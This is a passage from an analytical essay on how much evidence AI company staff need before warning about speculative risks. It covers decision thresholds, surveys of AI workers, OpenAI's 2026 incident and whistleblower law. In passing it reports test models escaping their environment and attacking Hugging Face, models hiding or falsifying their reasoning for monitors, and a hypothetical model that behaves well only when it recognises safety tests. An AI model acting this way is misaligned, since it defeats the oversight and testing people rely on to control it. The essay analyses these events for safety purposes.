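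The lenient rule finds six more real problems and costs about $57 million more, or roughly $9.4 million per additional problem. If finding a problem early saves the company less than that, the strict rule is better. If it saves $200 million, as in the engineer's case, the company should investigate all 1,000 concerns, but no safety team could do that.

Even under the strict rule, about ten out of eleven investigations find nothing. So a manager can't conclude that her bar is too low just because most of the concerns she investigates turn out to be false alarms.

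Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best cutoff. Here, the cutoff is the odds that a concern is false (99 to 1) multiplied by the cost of a needless investigation, then divided by the net gain from investigating a real concern. To justify an investigation, the evidence must be at least that many times more likely if the concern is real than if it is false. If the net gain is $1 million, the cutoff is about 25, so the evidence must be strong. If the net gain is $200 million, the cutoff is about 0.1, so an investigation could be worthwhile even when the evidence leans against the concern.

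The best cutoff therefore depends on the stakes and on how common real problems are, but people often keep the old cutoff when these change. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers set the cutoffs for early HIV tests when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose patients. False positives, which had wasted donated blood, now frightened healthy people. A company makes the same mistake if it requires as much evidence for a first conversation about a risk as it does for delaying a release.

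When nobody sets how much evidence a warning needs, people choose their own threshold. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks. Some technicians almost never reported cracks in intact specimens, and others nearly always did. Employees who have to guess how much evidence their company wants before they raise a risk may differ just as widely.

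### Easy to demonstrate, but not always important

The strict rule did fairly well in the example because real concerns were ten times as likely as false ones to come with data. A company can't count on this, because a demand for data favors concerns that are easy to demonstrate, and those may not be the most likely or the most serious. Swets and colleagues describe a similar problem in medical research. If researchers include only patients whose disease a pathologist has confirmed, they tend to get advanced cases, which are the easiest to diagnose.

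Of two concerns described earlier, a strict data rule would let through the leaked address but not the suspicion that a model recognizes safety tests. The screenshot of the address is proof, and if fixing the fault saves $100,000, the report is worth $100,000. The suspicion comes with no data, but if there is a 2% chance that it's right and $200 million is at stake, looking into it is worth $4 million before costs.

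A lack of evidence should make a concern less probable only if someone has run a test that could have found some. Suppose a concern has a 5% chance of being real, and a good test would catch the problem 90% of the time. If the company runs the test and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The chance stays at 5% if nobody has run the test, or if the test would find nothing whether or not the problem exists, as ordinary safety tests would for a model that detects them.

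Evidence has become plentiful in software security. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that people who report security flaws in curl now often include a working demonstration. Producing one used to be the hard part, but an AI model can now do it with a prompt or two. The models are still bad at judging how serious a flaw is, and some demonstrations rely on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg estimated that over 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity.

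In November 2026, Stenberg described in *curl on OSS-Scanner* a single email from Anthropic's automated scanner that reported 45 security vulnerabilities in curl, with code to reproduce them. Stenberg's team judged 41 of these to be real problems, but accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and considered the other 36 ordinary bugs.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multiplying p by L leads to absurd results if L has no upper limit. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, while the money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

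*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story without magic. A stranger in a pub wants a pint, and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. An employee could argue the same way. If she claims that delaying a model would prevent a $100 trillion loss, the $50 million delay is worthwhile even if the chance that she's right is only one in two million.

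No theory deals with this painlessly. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works 99.9% of the time, then for a hundred years at slightly lower odds, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is almost certainly worthless. They prove that anyone who values gambles must do one of three things:

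- give up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something vast enough;
- sometimes refuse an enormously better prize because it is very slightly less likely;
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A company that put a ceiling on L or ignored any p below one in a million would sometimes refuse an excellent trade, as the second option describes. Ignoring small chances altogether would be worse. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) points out that most views that would rule out working on long-term risks would also rule out wearing seat belts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. But he also calls it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else because of a one-in-a-quadrillion chance.

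There are some partial defenses. In Bostrom's story, Pascal says that he finds larger promises less believable, and an employee who keeps enlarging the loss should likewise ask whether it is becoming less likely. In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. This matters a great deal when p is tiny, because nobody can tell a chance of one in two million from one in two billion by introspection, and the case for the delay depends on which it is.

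The problem is also a much weaker reason to refuse a hearing than to refuse a delay. The thresholds of one in 50,000 and one in 1,000 are small, but they are far larger than one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger wants the whole wallet at once, whereas an employee with a strange worry is asking for a few hours, after which her manager can ask how anyone would check it. A company can reasonably refuse to delay a release over a minute probability, whatever the stakes, and still listen to the person who raises the worry.

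### When nobody knows the probability

The model may seem useless if nobody can estimate p. Narayanan and Kapoor made roughly this argument about the risk of extinction from AI. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) makes a similar point about climate change. Analysts know how to handle a harm when they can estimate its probability with reasonable confidence, but they have no agreed method for catastrophes when they can't.

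Governments often face this problem. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) gives the example of an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost at least $546 million, and its main estimates put the quantifiable benefits at no more than about $400 million. It went ahead, citing harms it couldn't price, such as the anguish of a parent who backs over their own child. Sunstein, who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends breakeven analysis for such cases. Officials ask how large the unknown benefit would have to be to justify the cost, and whether it could plausibly be that large.

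The thresholds for p work the same way. The people deciding only need to know whether p is above or below each threshold. Suppose the engineer's colleagues put the chance that she's right anywhere from 0.5% to 10%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 20, but every estimate is above the 0.1% needed for an investigation and below the 25% needed for a delay, so they can still agree to investigate and not to delay.

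If the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, Sunstein suggests looking for comparable cases. A company could record the outcome of every concern, as curl's developers do. Stenberg (2024) reported in *curl bug-bounty stats* that 73 of 477 submissions were real vulnerabilities, only three of them highly severe. Records like these would help an AI company estimate how often ordinary concerns turn out to be real, but they would help much less with a kind of failure that has never happened.

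When there is nothing to compare, Sunstein wants officials to state what would have to be true to justify the step. The engineer's manager might write that a delay makes sense only if the harmful preference grows with each generation of models. The company would then know what to find out, though the matter would not be settled.

### Weak concerns and limited attention

A lenient rule may attract more weak concerns. If it brought in another 1,000, none of which pointed to a real problem, the company would also investigate 300 of those. Finding each extra problem would then have to be worth about $19.4 million, instead of $9.4 million, to justify the lenient rule.

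Software projects have seen something like this. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the program that pays people to find flaws in its open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that it had received a surge of automated reports, the vast majority of them invalid. Stenberg recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the curl project had stopped paying for reports in February because of similar junk.

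But curl's later experience shows that a demand for evidence may not solve the problem, since it limits the number of reports only while evidence is hard to produce. By the autumn the junk reports had almost disappeared, but the developers were still overwhelmed. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg notes that each report takes hours or days to assess, and better ones take longer. In October the project began sorting reports by severity, so that only the most serious go through its private process and anyone can help with the rest.

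A more lenient rule on evidence would probably attract fewer junk reports from employees than from strangers hoping for a reward, because employees have to face their colleagues after a false alarm and many already hold beliefs that discourage them from speaking up. Nobody seems to have measured this, though.

Attention is the harder constraint, because a company can't hire experienced safety researchers as fast as employees can think of worries. The team of six described earlier can investigate 48 concerns a year. Under the lenient rule it would have 305, which is more than six years' work. When the team is fully booked, each new investigation displaces another, so a concern has to be more worth investigating than the one it would displace, as well as meet the 0.1% threshold.

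The team could take a quick first look at each concern before committing to a full investigation. Suppose one researcher spends a day on each of the 305 concerns, and this rules out 90% of the false ones but wrongly dismisses 20% of the real ones. About 36 concerns remain, and six of them are real, compared with the two real problems the strict rule would have found. The first looks take the team about ten weeks and the full investigations about nine months, so the work fits into a year.

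Doctors do much the same when they follow a quick screening test with a more expensive one. This still leaves many false alarms when the condition is rare. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for HIV testing at a company where about three in 1,000 employees were infected. Of those who tested positive on both the screening and confirmatory tests, six out of seven did not have the virus.

### Making a speculative concern testable

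An employee can greatly reduce the work of a first look by working out what she expects to happen if she's right. A colleague can't test a claim as vague as "the grading might be unsafe." The engineer might instead predict that if small models grade their successors for three generations, answers that make AI systems harder to supervise will become more common with each generation. She should also say what result would count against her, such as no change after three generations.

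Suppose she starts with a 2% chance of being right. Her small experiment would show the predicted drift 70% of the time if the problem is real, and 10% of the time by accident if it isn't. If the drift appears, the chance rises to 12.5%, which makes a full investigation an easy choice but doesn't justify a delay. If a second, independent experiment also shows it, the chance rises to 50%, well above the 25% needed for a delay. If the first experiment shows no drift, the chance falls to about 0.7%, and other concerns should probably take priority over hers.

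So a concern that starts with no data can meet the highest standard of evidence in stages, provided someone lets it past the lowest one. The second experiment has to be independent of the first, because if both used the same flawed method for scoring answers, the second result would add very little.

Some concerns, such as the suspicion that a model recognizes safety tests, would take a lot of work to test, and a manager may have no one to spare. He can still write the concern down, set a date to revisit it, and name an event that would prompt an earlier review, such as a new model that is better at telling tests from ordinary use. Google did part of this when it paused its program and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Without a date, the manager can easily put the concern off forever, and the researcher can't tell whether he has postponed it or forgotten it.

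A concern that could never produce a prediction, even in principle, deserves a hearing but not an investigation.

### Changing the figures

All these numbers are made up, so it matters which results depend on them. The table shows how likely a concern would have to be to justify a warning at three levels of preventable loss.

| Preventable loss (r × L) | Hearing ($4,000) | Investigation ($200,000) | Delay ($50 million) |
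|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.2% | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| $200 million | 0.002% | 0.1% | 25% |
| $20 billion | 0.00002% | 0.001% | 0.25% |

The thresholds vary by a factor of 10,000, so nobody should quote any of them as the right amount of evidence, but their order stays the same. A company should ask for the least evidence before it listens, more before it investigates, and the most before it delays, as long as listening is far less burdensome than investigating, and investigating far less burdensome than delaying.

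The case for investigating leniently is less secure. If only one concern in 1,000 were real, instead of one in 100, finding one more real problem would have to be worth about $93 million to justify the lenient rule. At one in 10,000, it would have to be worth more than $900 million, and the strict rule would be better even with $200 million at stake. A manager who thinks real dangers are that rare can therefore defend requiring data before an investigation, though it would be much harder to defend requiring data before a conversation.

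The one exception is when managers never act on what they hear. Then r is zero, and a hearing isn't worth holding no matter how likely the concern is.

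## Whether staff at AI companies keep quiet about unproven risks

Managers can't consider a worry that an engineer never mentions, however little time it would take to hear her out. During 2026 journalists reported a good deal about what people at AI companies tell their managers, and surveys have asked AI workers and researchers about their concerns. But nobody appears to have measured whether these people believe they need data before speaking up, so any sign of that belief has to come from evidence gathered for other purposes.

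When an AI company does nothing about a danger, outsiders can't tell whether some employees noticed it and kept quiet, whether they reported it to managers who did nothing, or whether nobody there thought it was dangerous. But telling staff that they can speak up without data would help only if some of them had been keeping quiet because they had none.

### A survey about staying quiet in meetings

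*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When the agency asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% said they feared losing company shares that they owned or would earn if they stayed.

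These answers are about fear, and the fear of losing shares may be rational. Suppose an engineer will receive $2 million in shares over the next three years. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $20,000, twenty times that of the engineer described earlier, who risked a promotion. She could decide that a doubtful warning isn't worth that risk without holding any unspoken belief about authority.

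The 82% figure can reflect little besides fear, because the question was about occasions when speaking felt risky. An employee who kept quiet because she had no data and thought it right to wait would have answered no if she took the question literally.

The question also combined three kinds of concern, so someone who said nothing when a colleague overstated a chatbot's accuracy counts the same as someone who said nothing about a suspicion that a model was deceiving its testers. Nearly a quarter of the respondents thought their company exaggerated what its AI could do, so some of the unspoken concerns may have been about marketing.

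A person who kept quiet only once is counted in the 82%. If employees each attended fifty meetings with a doubt in mind and had a one-in-thirty chance of keeping quiet at each, about 82% would keep quiet at least once and about half more than once, which is close to what Movchan found. So the results are compatible with a workforce that nearly always speaks up, but also with one in which half the staff keep quiet about almost everything. Some of those who kept quiet may also have told their manager privately after the meeting, which isn't silence in the researchers' sense.

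Milliken and colleagues got a similar figure, 85%, from 40 interviews in other industries two decades earlier. If both figures are roughly right, AI workers may be no quieter than other workers.

It is unclear how many people answered Movchan's survey or how the agency found them. What the figure means depends on whether it came from several hundred engineers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI or from people who add AI features to shopping websites.

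Another reason for caution is that Movchan, a public relations firm, gains when journalists repeat a striking number, and it has misled journalists before. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that it had pitched stories under the names of invented publicists. The portrait of one, "June Barton", had the watermark of a website that generates fake faces. The agency admitted the practice, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). This doesn't show that Movchan made up its survey, but it is a reason not to rely on the 82% without seeing how the agency got it.

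A more useful questionnaire would first ask employees whether they had a safety concern in the past three months and whether they could have demonstrated it. It would then ask whom they told. Those who told nobody could choose from several reasons, including lack of evidence, fear and futility.

### Two employees who warned OpenAI

The evidence is better about people who did speak up. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months later The New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives months before the attack. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The Straits Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI ignored employees who warned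 it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

According to the newspaper's account, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives replied to the two employees that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

According to a Chinese summary of the article (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognized that it needed to improve faster.

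The two employees evidently didn't think they had to wait for proof of harm. They put their worry in writing and sent it to the top of the company, so neither a rule against bypassing the boss nor a fear for their careers stopped them. (If the executives were their own managers, they had nobody to bypass.)

The executives don't seem to have set an impossible standard of evidence either. In the newspaper's account, they answered with a deadline and didn't ask for more data. Thiokol's managers called their engineers' data inconclusive, but OpenAI's executives might have given their employees the same answer even if the data had been much stronger. The case is therefore evidence of inaction, which could lead others to conclude that speaking up is futile. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI drew that conclusion.

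Their concern was also only partly speculative. Anyone with access could check whether the company was monitoring the tests, so the only uncertainty was what a model might do unwatched. There may have been some evidence about that too. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The employee also said that OpenAI carefully monitored the agents staff used on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. The emails probably described an ambiguous threat, with some warning signs already visible.

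The monitoring that the employees wanted was more like the photograph that Columbia's engineers asked for than like a postponed launch. It would have let the company find out whether something was wrong, and because the agents' attack went on over a weekend, a monitor might have caught it. The decision model implies that such a step needs fairly little evidence. The executives had a better reason to refuse if they thought monitoring would slow the tests a great deal, but their reported reply doesn't make clear whether they did.

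As with the shuttle disasters, people know about these emails because something went wrong. OpenAI's executives may have received dozens of other warnings about problems that never happened. However, current employees and outside security researchers told The New York Times that the exchange was typical of a company that didn't put security first. Their accounts make the two emails less likely to be a fluke, but don't show how many warnings there were or how many were right.

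More conventional warnings go back further. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. These are further examples of staff speaking up, but concerns about ordinary security don't require speculation about superhuman machines.

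Publicity about the emails could make written warnings rarer. Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, predicts that the news report will be the first exhibit if someone sues the company over its agents. Lawyers had this danger in mind when they advised businesses about engineers who email their supervisors. A company that takes the advice may get fewer emails even if just as many of its engineers are worried.

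### Learning from failures

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years there and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) repeats passages that TechCrunch quoted from the essay.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are getting larger as the systems become more capable. He would prefer AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft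 or reactors safe.

Trial and error works well when a chatbot gives out the wrong opening hours, because customers complain and someone corrects it, but it works badly for speculative risks, which haven't yet caused a failure to learn from. A company that mostly changes course after something breaks has in effect set a high bar for the evidence it needs to act, even if no manager ever announced one. Robinson also called the industry's measures of how well models match human values coarse, so employees who look for evidence before a failure may not have good enough tools to find it.

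This is the closest any reporting on OpenAI comes to the need-for-data belief, but Robinson was describing how the company makes decisions. He didn't say that his colleagues thought it improper to mention a worry without data. A new employee might well come to think so after watching which problems get attention. She might equally decide that raising the worry would be proper but pointless, and the essay doesn't show which reaction is more common.

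Robinson gave a different explanation for not pressing harder. He wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for bigger changes, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider such changes. Lack of time may keep people from raising a concern even if they aren't afraid, resigned or short of data. An employee can report a leaked address with a screenshot, but speculative concerns take longest to explain, so lack of time probably affects them most.

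OpenAI disputes that it only reacts. Pusateri told reporters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring to catch worrying behavior earlier in training. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

### Dismissals and promises not to criticize

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and so broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Bot Mutiny, citing The Wall Street Journal, says they were safety researchers accused of a leak. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) presents the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI has limited tolerance for dissent.

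If the company's account is right, the three were dismissed over confidentiality, and the case has nothing to do with unproven risks. But colleagues who can't check that account may draw a wider lesson, as the woman in financial services did after her coworker was rebuked. An employee might hesitate to write down a doubt about a model, even for her manager, for fear of where the document could end up. This effect is plausible, but no one has reported asking OpenAI's staff what they concluded from the dismissals.

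Some companies also restrict what staff say to outsiders. Many employees at Google DeepMind's London laboratory had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to get the job. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that dozens of them had joined a discussion of the clause, and that some openly criticized it by comparing it to George Orwell's *1984*. One told the Post that even if Google couldn't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

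This is a clear example of fear, but the clause applies to public criticism. A researcher who tells her manager that a test may be flawed isn't disparaging Google. The clause may still affect internal warnings indirectly, because a manager has less reason to respond to one if he knows the employee can't take it elsewhere. The staff who met to complain about the clause were themselves speaking up inside the company about an awkward subject.

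OpenAI had a similar dispute in May 2024, when Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and wouldn't do so. It removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. The old terms applied to people who were leaving, but some current employees would have known of them and may still fear losing their shares.

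None of these measures depends on how much evidence someone has. A well-documented criticism of Google would breach the clause just as a hunch would, and might harm Google more.

### Researchers who worry about something else

Some employees say nothing about speculative dangers because they aren't worried about them. The best evidence on how common this is comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of people who had written papers on AI and related subjects. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6% responded in June and July 2024, and the team analyzed 4,260 completed surveys.

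One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories. The table shows the four most common, followed by those closest to the speculative risks that concern AI safety researchers.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
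| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| People losing control over their lives or a sense of purpose | 1.0% |

Only about 126 people named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The last five rows add up to 12%, but the true share is probably a little lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. So most AI researchers, at least in 2024, would have named something else as their biggest worry.

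A company with a thousand such people might therefore receive very few warnings about extinction even if nobody kept quiet. If the survey's percentages applied, 34 of them would name extinction as their greatest worry. An outsider who expected hundreds of warnings could think employees were keeping quiet when they weren't concerned.

But the survey can't show how much silence there is, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask whether people, including the 34, had told anyone about their worries. They also asked for only one worry. A researcher who expects AI to spread misinformation, and sees a 2% chance that it will also kill everyone, might reasonably name either. In another survey, in 2023, 2,778 AI researchers were asked directly for the probability of extinction or a similar disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize that approach for treating researchers as forecasters and hiding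 how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own question avoids prompting people, but it misses any worry beyond the one each person names.

The need-for-data belief could also have influenced the survey answers. Someone who drops every worry she can't support with data may never come to think of extinction as one of her worries, so she would report being worried about misinformation instead.

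Most of the respondents didn't work at AI companies either. About 77% were at universities or research organizations, and the other 23% included people in government. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. That comparison can't be very precise, since 3% of the respondents outside universities and research organizations is only about 30 people. Few of them, if any, are likely to have worked with the most advanced models.

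Views may also have changed since 2024, when no AI model had yet broken out of a test and attacked another company. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In Movchan's survey, 72% said they would personally support a pause on AI capabilities. The agency may have reached an unusual group, but opinion could also have shifted considerably in two years.

### Staff and executives who speak openly

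Many people at AI companies discuss unproven risks in public. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who are outspoken online and repeatedly clash with their companies' strategies. More than 1,000 AI company employees backed a petition called "pacing the frontier." Vice presidents at Meta and Google supported a July 2026 letter asking the US government to be more cautious about AI development, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026).

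Speaking up sometimes works, too. After some researchers publicly criticized a political group that promotes AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to donate another $25 million to it. Staff also take some credit for the company's shift from opposing regulation to cooperating more with state lawmakers. These examples suggest that at least the people involved were not kept quiet by fear or a sense of futility.

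They may not be typical, however. Companies have strong reasons to keep the best researchers happy, because they are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who maintains a training system or reads customer complaints has much less influence. Journalists also seldom hear from employees who keep quiet about their concerns.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues who were still there endorsed his concerns. They may have shared his worries but kept quiet until he spoke. Or they may have been raising the same concerns inside Anthropic for months, in which case his resignation only gave them a larger audience.

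Executives also talk about such risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. An employee of either company who says that AI might escape human control is agreeing with her bosses, so she is unlikely to offend or embarrass them.

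Saying that a particular test is worthless takes more nerve than discussing AI risk in general. The researcher who suspected that her company's model recognized safety tests could have talked about deceptive AI with her manager, and he might have enjoyed it, but her question on Thursday would have cast doubt on his results. Most of the evidence of openness is about the general subject, which executives' public statements make respectable. Those statements do little to make it easier to question a specific test.

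Much of this speech also came after the evidence. The July letter appeared eight days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Coxon and Robinson went public later. People who believe they need solid data can be expected to speak up once they have some, so the warnings in the second half of 2026 don't show that employees lack this belief. Warnings from before the attack are more informative, and the best example is the two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives months earlier. A researcher studying the belief could begin by counting how many others did the same.

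More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies told Mills that many staff no longer think the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some of their fears have evidence behind them. The sources said the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Other fears are still predictions. One researcher said that if companies make models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick people successfully. The researcher was willing to share this speculative concern, and the mechanism behind it, with a journalist.

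The article describes debates over whether to release new models or even to train them, so staff had evidently been arguing about these questions at work. Several employees said that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and those who knew most about the models feared that their bosses would put profit first. These comments suggest that employees had spoken up and expected little to come of it. They also spoke anonymously, which may reflect a fear of punishment or a duty of confidentiality. Both companies replied that they were willing to slow down. Anthropic cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security, and OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

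### Skeptics may hold back too

People who doubt the more speculative risks could have their own reasons for keeping quiet. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, as saying that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because they think it comes at the expense of other problems. She doesn't say that they hide this from their employers, but some probably do.

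Suppose an engineer works at a company whose chief executive often warns of catastrophe. She thinks one of the company's safety evaluations, which delays every release by six weeks, couldn't detect a dangerous model. She has no data because nobody has ever tested the evaluation on a model known to be dangerous. Colleagues she likes designed it, and her manager has praised it in front of the whole company. Each of the beliefs that stopped the worried researcher could stop her too.

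Which side finds it harder to speak may depend on the company and even the team. Qureshi, in notes on a podcast interview, describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which would discourage people from voicing fears about catastrophe. They would worry more about looking foolish to their peers than to their boss. On a safety team, though, an engineer might be more embarrassed to admit she finds such fears exaggerated. The London survey suggests that companies do have doubters. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4% elsewhere.

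A company that persuaded all its staff to speak up without solid data would probably hear more warnings about its models and more complaints that its precautions were useless. Some of those complaints would be right, so the company would need to test them as well as the warnings.

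## What laws and company channels ask a worried employee to show

An employee who can't tell whether a doubt is worth reporting might look for a written rule, such as those in whistleblower laws. These laws protect people only for certain kinds of report and specify what they must believe when reporting.

Most of these whistleblower laws cover reports that another law has been broken. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the signatories because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

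Lawmakers in California, the European Union and the US Congress have since dealt with the problem differently. A good example for comparing their approaches is the researcher who suspects that her company's model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. She can explain how training might have produced this tendency, but no test has shown it, and her company has run every test it promised to run.

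### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research group LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. The list is probably longer now, since companies keep training larger models.

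Any employee of such a company may report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. For example, an employee could report that a large developer had ignored its own published safety framework. But only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger when no law has been broken. LawAI thinks a court may have to decide who counts, because a broad reading would include everyone in information security and a narrow one only part of the safety team. The researcher probably qualifies, but someone who reads customer complaints probably doesn't, and neither do contractors.

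The text on FindLaw also requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines that risk as a model foreseeably contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. LawAI notes that the risk might not count if a model threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents.

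Finally, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals such a danger. Roughly, she must believe it herself and know facts that could lead a sensible person in her position to believe it too. She doesn't have to prove it or turn out to be right.

The researcher can argue that a model that fools its testers might also evade its developer's control. But she would struggle to show that the danger is specific and substantial, because she has no sign that this model has that tendency. The law doesn't say how probable a disaster must be. She could argue that even a 2% chance of one is a substantial danger, and the company could answer that she has no reason to suspect this model more than any other. A court might agree with either, so she can't be sure the law would protect her. LawAI expects the high threshold to discourage potential whistleblowers, because people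 can seldom tell exactly how much harm a new kind of risk could do.

The researcher's position would be much stronger if someone caught the model deceiving the company's monitors in ordinary use, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The company would then have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and any employee with reasonable cause to believe it hadn't done so could report that failure. Her protection is therefore firmest after the model has shown the tendency, when her warning is least needed.

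### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people. Koivula and Koch's guide to it lists employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers. Since August 2, 2026, the directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Before then, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who reported such violations had no automatic legal protection from retaliation.

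The EU directive counts "reasonable suspicions" as reportable information, so an employee does not need proof, but the suspicions must concern a breach. A breach is either an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, and it must have happened already or be very likely to happen.

The directive protects suspicions about companies, so it may not cover the researcher's suspicion about a model. Her best argument is that a company defeats the purpose of the AI Act's rules on systemic risk if it uses tests the model can recognize. The company would reply that it followed those rules. If there is a breach only when the model really does recognize the tests, she also has to call the breach very likely, and she may think the chance is 2%. The directive probably doesn't protect her unless a court reads the rules' purpose broadly.

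NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, wants the European Commission to extend the EU whistleblower directive beyond the areas of EU law it now covers. This would help people who report other kinds of breach, but not necessarily those whose concern involves no breach.

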